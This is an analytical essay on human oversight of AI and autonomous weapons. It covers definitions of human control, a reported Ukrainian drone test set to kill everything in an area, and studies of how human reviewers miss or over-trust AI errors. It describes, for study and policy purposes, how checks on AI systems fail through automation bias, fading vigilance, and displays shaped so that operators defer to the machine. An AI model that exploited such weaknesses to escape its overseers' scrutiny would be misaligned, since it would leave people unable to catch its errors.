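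Li and colleagues also work out how long a system can run between checks. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier steps were correct, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that guarantee at or above a target τ, the longest permissible run is:

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the system can take 13 steps before the next check. The formula is meant for AI agents, but it applies to weapons too. If a drone picks a legitimate target 99% of the time, and its commander wants to be 95% sure that it makes no mistakes, it can make five attacks on one authorisation. The commander would need a trustworthy figure for p, which is hard to get when an enemy is trying to fool the drone. Still, the calculation shows that a decision to launch is little evidence of human control without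 some limit on how much the machine may do afterwards.

### Selecting and attacking targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking means using force against it. By this test, a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person selects the target and fires.

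This test focuses on the part of the job that people worry about. But a defibrillator does much the same thing when it detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock. The test can identify what a machine does alone, but not whether that is objectionable.

It is also unclear how specific a person's choice must be for the person, rather than the machine, to have selected the target. The Phalanx operator has decided that the gun should shoot at incoming missiles but hasn't chosen any particular missile.

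American policy distinguishes a specific group of targets from a type of target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An officer who sends a missile against the tanks now crossing a bridge has selected a specific group, but if the officer sends a drone to look for any tank of a particular model, the drone selects the target and is therefore an autonomous weapon.

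### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive bans neither kind of weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says the omission was intentional, but many people, including some senior officials, believe the directive requires a human in the loop.

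The directive does also require a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or ask an operator before continuing. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before military units can use them. Supervised defensive weapons such as the Phalanx are exempt from this extra review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in urgent cases.

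Horowitz takes human judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. He imagines a future air-to-air missile fired where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with an image-recognition algorithm. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He thinks the commander and the operator have supplied the necessary judgment, as they do when they use today's radar-guided missiles. He would drop the language of loops because it suggests a continuous supervision that many existing weapons don't have. The exception is nuclear weapons, for which the American nuclear policy of 2022 promises a human in the loop.

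Nearly every weapon passes under this reading, since somebody always sends it, so the word "appropriate" has to rule out the bad cases. The directive's glossary doesn't define the word, and Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 update missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. A machine may recognise enemy ships or aircraft accurately, but judging whether an individual is a combatant is much harder. This suggests a sensible meaning for "appropriate", that people should decide closer to the act where the surroundings are more confusing, but the directive leaves this to the officials who apply it.

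The policy may be about to change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. It passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since the 2023 text.

### What the machine asks the person

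Another approach is to look at how much the person's answer can change the result. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a human. They call a question "real" if the answer affects which outcomes remain possible, leaving aside the option of an emergency stop.

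This gives them three human roles, which they illustrate with a program that plans a driver's route:

- Trivial monitoring: the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. The program proposes one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.
- Endpoint action: the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result. The program proposes several routes, and the driver picks one.
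- Involved interaction: the machine asks several real questions and does more work between them. The driver and the program settle the destination, the departure time and the stops together.

Under this classification, a soldier who must approve or reject each strike that a drone proposes is doing only trivial monitoring, because the choice is between striking the drone's target and not striking. This is awkward because such a soldier is the standard example of a human in the loop. To give the soldier an endpoint action, the drone would have to offer several targets.

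That seems to undervalue refusal. A driver who rejects a proposed route still needs a plan, but rejecting a proposed strike may save someone's life. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be crucial for safety, but they argue that a person who can only say yes or no has no influence on how the machine arrived at its proposal.

They prefer involved interaction because each real question gives the person more influence and reveals something about what the machine is doing. But it may be hard to tell whether a question is real, since a program could ask for an answer and then ignore it. The mathematics also leaves out human limits. In principle, 20 yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one menu of 2²⁰ (about a million) routes, but nobody could choose sensibly from a menu that long.

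Chiodo and colleagues deliberately exclude what people contribute during development and training. A defibrillator therefore counts as trivial monitoring at best, and only when someone with a magnet is nearby. It would rank higher if the doctor's settings counted as answers to the machine's requests for input, so the result depends on when one starts counting human contributions. Raising its rank by making it request more input during a cardiac arrest would be a bad idea.

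### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. According to Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law writing for the Modern War Institute, the group proposed three elements. The people planning an attack must have enough information about the target, the area and the weapon's effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those responsible must be accountable for the outcome.

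Trabucco objects to each element, arguing that the laws of war already require the information, that accountability comes only after the attack, and that requiring a positive action by an operator would lose the speed that makes an autonomous weapon useful. Losing speed is a drawback of control, but it doesn't show that a weapon is under control without the operator's action, and Trabucco accepts that such an action would qualify as control.

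Her own proposal is to look for control throughout a weapon's life, from its design to the planning of an operation to the attack itself. She describes an imaginary drone that has found a vehicle about to enter a residential area. With 15 seconds left, it asks for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six non-combatants. It would be odd to examine only the operator's conduct, because someone designed the drone to treat silence as permission, or allowed it to operate that way, and that choice mattered more than anything the operator did in those 15 seconds.

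Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), give the phrase a more exact sense. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would differ accordingly.
- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

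The conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions when they act from a capacity of their own that responds to reasons. The theory also explains why drunk drivers are responsible for crashes they were too drunk to avoid. They decided to drink while sober, and we can trace the crash back to that decision. Neither condition requires anyone to approve the individual act.

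A person who clicks "approve" on every strike a drone proposes, without understanding how it picks targets, is in the loop but adds nothing to tracking, because seeing a child on the screen would not change their answer. Tracing can't end with this person either, because they don't understand the system. It might lead to a commander or engineer who does, but then the control comes from them and not from the click. Chiodo and colleagues cite another list of requirements, under which an overseer needs to understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and want the right outcome. The person clicking "approve" may have only the power to intervene.

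A defibrillator that shocks a patient who is asleep and alone largely satisfies both conditions, even though nobody is watching. It responds to the most important fact, whether the heart is in a dangerous rhythm, and it does what the patient and doctor wanted. The doctor also understands the device and chose its settings.

It doesn't satisfy them perfectly. A dying patient who no longer wants to be revived has a strong reason to refuse the next shock, but the device can't detect that reason, so a doctor has to switch the shocks off. Control therefore still depends on people keeping the settings in line with what the patient wants, but it doesn't require them to approve each shock.

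This theory handles both examples better than the loop does, but it doesn't specify how many reasons a system must respond to before the control is meaningful. It also allows more than some of its supporters may like, because if a defibrillator can be under meaningful human control while acting alone, a sufficiently discriminating drone might be too. People who believe a human must choose each killing need something closer to Article 36's positive action. The American government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than existing guided weapons receive. That is a fair objection to requiring constant supervision, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require it.

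### A landmine, a missile and a field in Ukraine

A soldier who buries a landmine chooses where and when to bury it. The mine may explode under an enemy soldier a week later or under a farmer 30 years later. It contains no AI and usually no computer, and it is debatable whether a pressure plate "selects" anybody. The American directive excludes mines, so this question doesn't arise under it.

Laying a landmine is a clear example of a human decision that settles very little, because the soldier doesn't know who will die, when, or whether the war will be over by then. The mine also fails the tracking condition, because it responds only to weight, which has no bearing on whether the person should be killed. Some mines, such as the Claymore, can instead be fired by remote control after a soldier sees who is in front of them. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines relies on this difference,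 prohibiting mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier fires.

Homing missiles are harder to classify because the classification depends on how people use them as well as on how they work. Some lock on before launch, so the pilot has chosen the aircraft they will chase. Others lock on afterwards, when a sensor in the nose switches on and searches the area ahead. The American directive calls these semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the sensor will see only the targets they selected. If a pilot fired the same missile into a crowded sky with no particular aircraft in mind, it would presumably count as autonomous.

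Horowitz says that an AI missile differs from existing ones only in having a smarter sensor. He seems right about flights that last a minute or two. But a smarter sensor also lets a commander send a weapon further and leave it searching for longer, while knowing less about what it will find. A launch decision that now covers the next minute could later cover a whole day. Somewhere between a minute and a day, the commander stops choosing a target and instead chooses an area for the weapon to search.

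Ukrainian drones may already have crossed that line. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report of June 10, 2026 that a test two years earlier had used fully autonomous drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He said that the drones flew in "Terminator Mode", with no video and no link to an operator, and that his company had not repeated the trial. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that the test involved ten drones and killed at least two people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*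 (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

If the account is true, a person chose the area and launched the drones, presumably because Russian soldiers were there, but nobody chose the individual soldiers. The drones would count as autonomous weapons under the American definition, since whoever is in a field is not a specific target group. They also perform both functions the ICRC calls critical. Tracing looks possible, because Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the people who launched the drones knew what they would do. Tracking looks poor, because a soldier trying to surrender gives a strong reason not to attack, and a drone that kills everything it sees can't respond to that reason.

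A defender of the test could compare drones to artillery. Gunners who shell a field also kill whoever is there, often without seeing them, and few people would deny that a human decided to do it. If choosing a field to shell is a human decision, choosing a field for drones to attack seems to be one too.

A shell flies towards a point that the gunner chose, while a drone follows people as they move and could carry on killing outside the chosen area if its navigation failed. Even so, the comparison weakens the claim that no human decided anything in Ukraine. A drone programmed to kill everyone makes few decisions itself. One programmed to spare medics and surrendering soldiers would make more of the choices that people want to keep for humans, but it would probably kill fewer of the wrong people.

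Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes another case, from July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and they had no link to it in flight. It hit a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". But the drone doesn't seem to have selected the victims either. It was heading for the tanks when it hit the building, as a stray shell might. The human decision that led to these deaths was to send an experimental weapon over a place where civilians were sheltering. Approving the tanks as a target once more before impact might not have prevented them.

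### Is the line too vague to use?

These cases make it seem that nobody can say where human decision ends. According to Just Security, people don't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and Trabucco reports no consensus on the threshold for meaningful human control. If the line is that unclear, a government could describe almost any weapon as under human control, and a rule requiring a human decision would constrain nobody.

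The usual reply is that a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. A sniper who studies a man through a telescopic sight and shoots him has decided to kill him, while a soldier who buried a mine 30 years ago did not decide to kill the farmer who steps on it. Lawmakers can also draw a precise line through a vague area, as they do when they set a voting age.

This reply shows that the distinction isn't meaningless, but it is less helpful for the weapons governments are arguing about. Unlike a sniper's rifle, these weapons search an area for a type of target, and many of them fall between the clear cases. A precise rule could still limit the size of the area or the length of the search, though the exact limits would be partly arbitrary.

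The term "human decision" is vague, but people also disagree about what it should require. When a person clicks "approve" without understanding, the decision is clearly human if approval is what counts and clearly not if control is. A more precise definition won't settle that disagreement, because one side wants a person to catch mistakes and the other wants a person to choose each death. If the aim is to catch mistakes, a person may do more good by setting a threshold months earlier than by approving a strike at the last second. Choosing each death requires the person to know, at the moment of choosing, whom the weapon will kill. The Ukrainian drones don't meet that requirement, and neither does a good deal of ordinary artillery.

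## Does a human check make a system safer? The evidence

Most human-in-the-loop rules assume that a person catches enough of a machine's errors to outweigh the errors the person adds. Researchers can test this assumption, but not the separate moral claim that a person ought to choose each death.

Some simple algebra shows what such a test has to measure. Suppose a machine gets a share e of cases wrong. A person reviews every case, corrects a share c of the wrong answers, and changes a share s of the right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers left at the end is

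e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The review therefore helps only if ec is larger than (1 − e)s, which is harder to achieve when the machine is more accurate. If the machine is wrong in 20% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, the review helps as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than one right answer in eight. If the machine is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer has to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200.

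The algebra counts all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. A reviewer who adds several harmless mistakes for each disaster averted may be worth having. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* argues that a sensible person will only go wrong within limits, while a machine's rare failures can be much more extreme. It mentions two pricing algorithms that drove the price of a book about flies to $23 million, an error almost any bookseller would have spotted at a glance and stopped. Most experiments on human checks measure average performance, so they may undervalue a person whose main use is to stop the most extreme errors.

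### What a check needs

To catch a machine's error, a person has to be paying attention when it happens. They also need some evidence about the case that the machine didn't supply, the skill to interpret it, enough time, and the authority to refuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for being in control of anything, which includes sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, intervening, and having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Strength in one of these requirements doesn't make up for the lack of another, so a captain with full authority and decades of experience still can't catch an error that nothing in the cockpit reveals.

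Attention fades when nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated watching a radar screen by having volunteers watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this a loss of vigilance. Supervising a reliable machine requires the same kind of watching, and people may even do it less well when the machine is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

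Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it misses, even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A doctor might prescribe the wrong drug because a program suggested it, or overlook a tumour because the program didn't mark it. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It differs from loss of vigilance because it can affect someone who is alert and looking at the evidence. It also gets stronger as a machine's output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. It is therefore likely to weaken checks most on the systems that people understand least.

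Independent evidence is hard to get because a human and an AI can influence each other. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses published case records and finds that when a doctor asks an AI for a second opinion, the doctor's reasoning can change the AI's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. If the doctor is wrong and the AI then agrees, the agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

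People can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but AI assistance brought no average improvement because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for early cancer in the gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. In only about 8% did a correct suggestion lead them to change a wrong first answer to the right one. Telling people to be more sceptical is therefore not a general solution, because it would raise both c and s.

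### People and machines against the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

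On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. So someone who already knew which of the two was better would, on average, have done best to use that one alone.

The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

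| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the hotel review task, for every hundred answers, people changed four more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The researchers think this is because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, and people who are bad at it don't. That fits the algebra, but it is a problem for human-in-the-loop rules, which usually require a person to make the final decision. A person did so in more than 95% of the systems studied, and this did harm in exactly the cases where the machine was better.

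Most of that AI was an older kind that sorts or predicts rather than writing text. The same team therefore built AI agents that keep searching for new experiments on generative AI and updating the analysis. By October 2026, according to *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the analysis covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human audits of their work were small. However, two largely separate sets of studies now show the same pattern.

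Neither analysis provides much evidence about life-critical systems. Many of the participants were students or paid online workers, and tasks such as judging hotel reviews put no lives at risk. Trained professionals might be better checkers, so the trials with doctors are more relevant.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

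Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with severe breathing trouble. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A real model, trained on X-rays and laboratory results, supplied the predictions. On the conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians with no AI chose correctly 62% of the time, while those who saw its wrong predictions did so 50% of the time, about the same as guessing.

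The problem persists with more recent language models, and training in AI doesn't seem to be enough protection. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, on six invented cases. Physicians offered advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those offered advice without them, even though consulting it was optional.

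In these experiments, c, the share of a machine's errors that people catch, is often half or less. The experimenters made machine errors common (nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong), so the results don't show how often doctors go wrong in practice. A lower error rate in real use means fewer bad suggestions to catch, but it probably also makes each one harder to notice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts reading tissue samples, AI improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned an initially correct answer in 7% of consultations. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the effects worse.

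Records from ordinary hospital work are harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned how good the AI was or stopped looking so hard, and the rejection rate alone can't show which. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, neither a radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. This could be because many of the overrides were mistakes or because the treatment worked.

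### Doctors with AI against AI alone

If people miss about half of a machine's errors, a check might still be worthwhile as long as they rarely change its right answers to wrong ones. Three trials with language models on difficult written cases are relevant here, and in each the researchers also scored the model alone.

The oldest is a 2024 trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, in which half of 50 American physicians could use GPT-4. Access to the model barely helped, which surprised many people, but GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, so the trial matters as history. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the physicians had used the model badly. They customised GPT-4 to give its own assessment, compare it with the physician's and point out where the two disagreed, then tested this version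 with 70 physicians using the same scoring scheme. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, and counted a case as solved if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
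|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors alone |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the second trial, a better workflow nearly closed the gap between the AI alone and the doctors using it, and the remaining difference may be due to chance. In the kidney trial the gap was about 20 points. The doctors there gave an answer, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. The doctor adopted the correction in 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. Doctors who started with the right answer and saw a wrong suggestion changed to a wrong answer in only one of 69 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 8%.

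So these doctors were fairly safe from automation bias, which should reassure anyone worried about doctors blindly obeying a machine. But they also rejected about half of the AI's helpful advice, which could leave a patient's kidney disease undiagnosed even though the AI had identified it.

These results don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor, because, as Bentegeac and colleagues point out, someone had already gathered the facts in these cases and arranged them around a single diagnosis. Real patients forget to mention things, and a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A human check can also work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI from Google. When they worked with it, they usually spotted the fabrications and made fewer errors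 overall. But the trial did not test AMIE alone, so it remains unclear whether cardiologists using AMIE would do better than AMIE by itself.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Written cases can't show whether patients end up better off. The best evidence on that for the scan reader, one of the eight cases, is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

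In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at. This procedure cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which implies that well over four-fifths of the women in the AI group had a single human reader.

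Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without AI, and false alarms were no more common. These percentages could overstate the benefit if some of the extra cancers were slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, are a stricter measure because screening failed to find them in time and they are often aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases).

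ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded, though not by much.

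The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. Jessie Gommers, its first author, told ecancer that it does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every scan. She is right, but the trial is evidence against the idea that more human checks always make a system safer. Most women in the AI group had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two, and screening still found more cancer in that group than in the group without AI.

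A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further and let AI clear low-risk scans without a human reader. Radiologists read only about a third of the scans, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the programme also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer. The higher detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cancers the AI wrongly cleared. Those women went home with a normal result, and researchers can count the missed cancers only through later follow-up, as the Swedish team did.

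### Losing the skill

A check that works today might not work in ten years if the people doing it get out of practice. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and many now use AI that highlights them on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

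Detection may have fallen because doctors who get used to a highlighted screen search less carefully when the highlighting is off. But nobody randomly assigned these doctors to use AI, so other changes at the clinics over the same period could also explain the drop, such as the number of patients or which patients had the procedure without AI. The researchers adjusted for some differences, including age and sex, and say only that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. The result is a warning sign, but probably not yet a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

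Loss of skill matters most when the plan is for a person to take over after the machine fails. A colonoscopist without AI is still doing a familiar job. An airline pilot whose autopilot disconnects in a storm may have to do something they rarely do by hand, and a driver who supervises a nearly perfect car would get almost no practice. As the machine improves, the work provides less practice, so more of the person's skill has to come from deliberate training.

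### Pilots, missiles and the wrong aircraft

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of the three units that measure its speed and angle to the airflow began sending false readings. A flaw in the software that filters out such errors let a few through, and the flight computers reacted as if the aircraft was about to stall. They pushed its nose down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick, at first with no effect, and then recovered control. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again. The crew diverted to a nearby airfield and landed. More than 100 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died.

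The pilots could not prevent either dive, because the computers acted faster than they could. They recovered from both and landed the faulty aircraft safely despite a stream of false warnings. Australian investigators knew of no other dive caused by this flaw in over 28 million hours of flight by that family of aircraft. No realistic test programme would have found the flaw, so it was valuable to have people on board who could deal with an unforeseen failure.

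The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had much less chance. A system called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was climbing too steeply, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to his first officer, who lost control. All 189 people aboard died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew didn't know it existed.

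Pilots had heard of MCAS by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The crew switched off the motor MCAS used to move the tail surface, as Boeing advised, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed, without good evidence, that pilots would recognise such a failure and respond correctly within seconds.

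The Qantas crew had more time because they were flying high, and they could see from the horizon and their other instruments that the computers were wrong. The Lion Air crew were at around 5,000 feet with alarms that contradicted each other. Differences like these probably explain the different outcomes better than any difference in the pilots' ability.

A person operating a weapon may have only the machine's own display to look at. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets. In March a Patriot classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot's operation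 was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. Both are sensible preparation for a mass missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen at least once.

The USS Vincennes shot down the wrong aircraft for a different reason. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from a nearby Iranian airport. Davidovic (2022) explains in *What's Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* that the ship's combat system, Aegis, can track more than 100 targets and that a commander can set it to different levels of autonomy. Aegis data showed the airliner climbing, as a civilian flight would, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. He authorised a missile launch, and all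 290 people on Iran Air flight 655 died. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked correctly and that crew members under stress had interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

The Vincennes crew misread correct information from the machine, so the case is an example of the kind of error s represents, not of automation bias. But it doesn't show that Aegis should have decided alone. The system's data showed that the aircraft was climbing but not that it was an airliner, and in a fully automatic setting Aegis might have fired as well.

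### The saves nobody records

A count of these cases would mean very little, although it would look bad for the human check, with one success for the pilots of Qantas 72 against five aircraft lost with people present. Investigators examine accidents because something went badly wrong, so their reports are full of checks that failed. When a pilot corrects an autopilot's odd turn, or an officer sees that a "missile" is moving too slowly to be one, there is usually no accident and often no report.

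On the evening before Lion Air 610 crashed, the same 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same fault. The crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. They reported some of the symptoms to the mechanics but left out important ones, including that the aircraft had kept pushing its own nose down. If the aircraft had not crashed the next morning, hardly anyone would know that the crew had saved it. Stanislav Petrov's judgment in 1983 that the Soviet Union was not under attack also stayed secret until the 1990s.

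Nobody knows how many such saves there are. If crews correct a dangerous computer error once in every 10,000 flights, removing them would be a disaster, but the accident reports we have now would not show it. Automatic systems also correct people's mistakes without anyone recording it, as when a flight computer prevents a tired pilot from stalling the aircraft. Case reports can show how a check fails, which is useful for designing the next one, but they can't show whether the check does more good than harm.

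Safety figures from systems that already run without a person can supply some of the missing evidence, as Waymo's crash record does for taxis. For a system that has always had an operator, someone has to find out what the machine would have done without one. A hospital can do this cheaply by recording the AI's answer on every scan and comparing it with what happened to the patient. An airline would need simulators, because it can't remove the pilots from real flights to find out.

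### Are bad checks a reason for better ones?

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, argues that human control does not guarantee safe AI, because some systems work better without a person. The clearest examples are systems that have to act faster than anyone can respond. She also argues, more originally, that a human check can be an illusion even when the person has plenty of time.

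She considers a weapon that proposes targets to an operator, where developers test the machine and the operator together. Suppose the operators keep rejecting correct proposals whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers change the display to hide that object, and the operators start to agree with the machine, so the combined system scores better. But the developers have changed what the operators see until they accept the machine's judgment, and it isn't clear in what sense the operators still control the weapon.

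From the point of view of safety alone, that is fine if it leads to fewer wrong targets. But when there is a real school bus, an operator who sees only what helps them agree with the machine lacks the independent evidence needed to catch its error. The change improves results on the cases the developers tested but weakens the check in the cases they didn't think of, where it is most needed.

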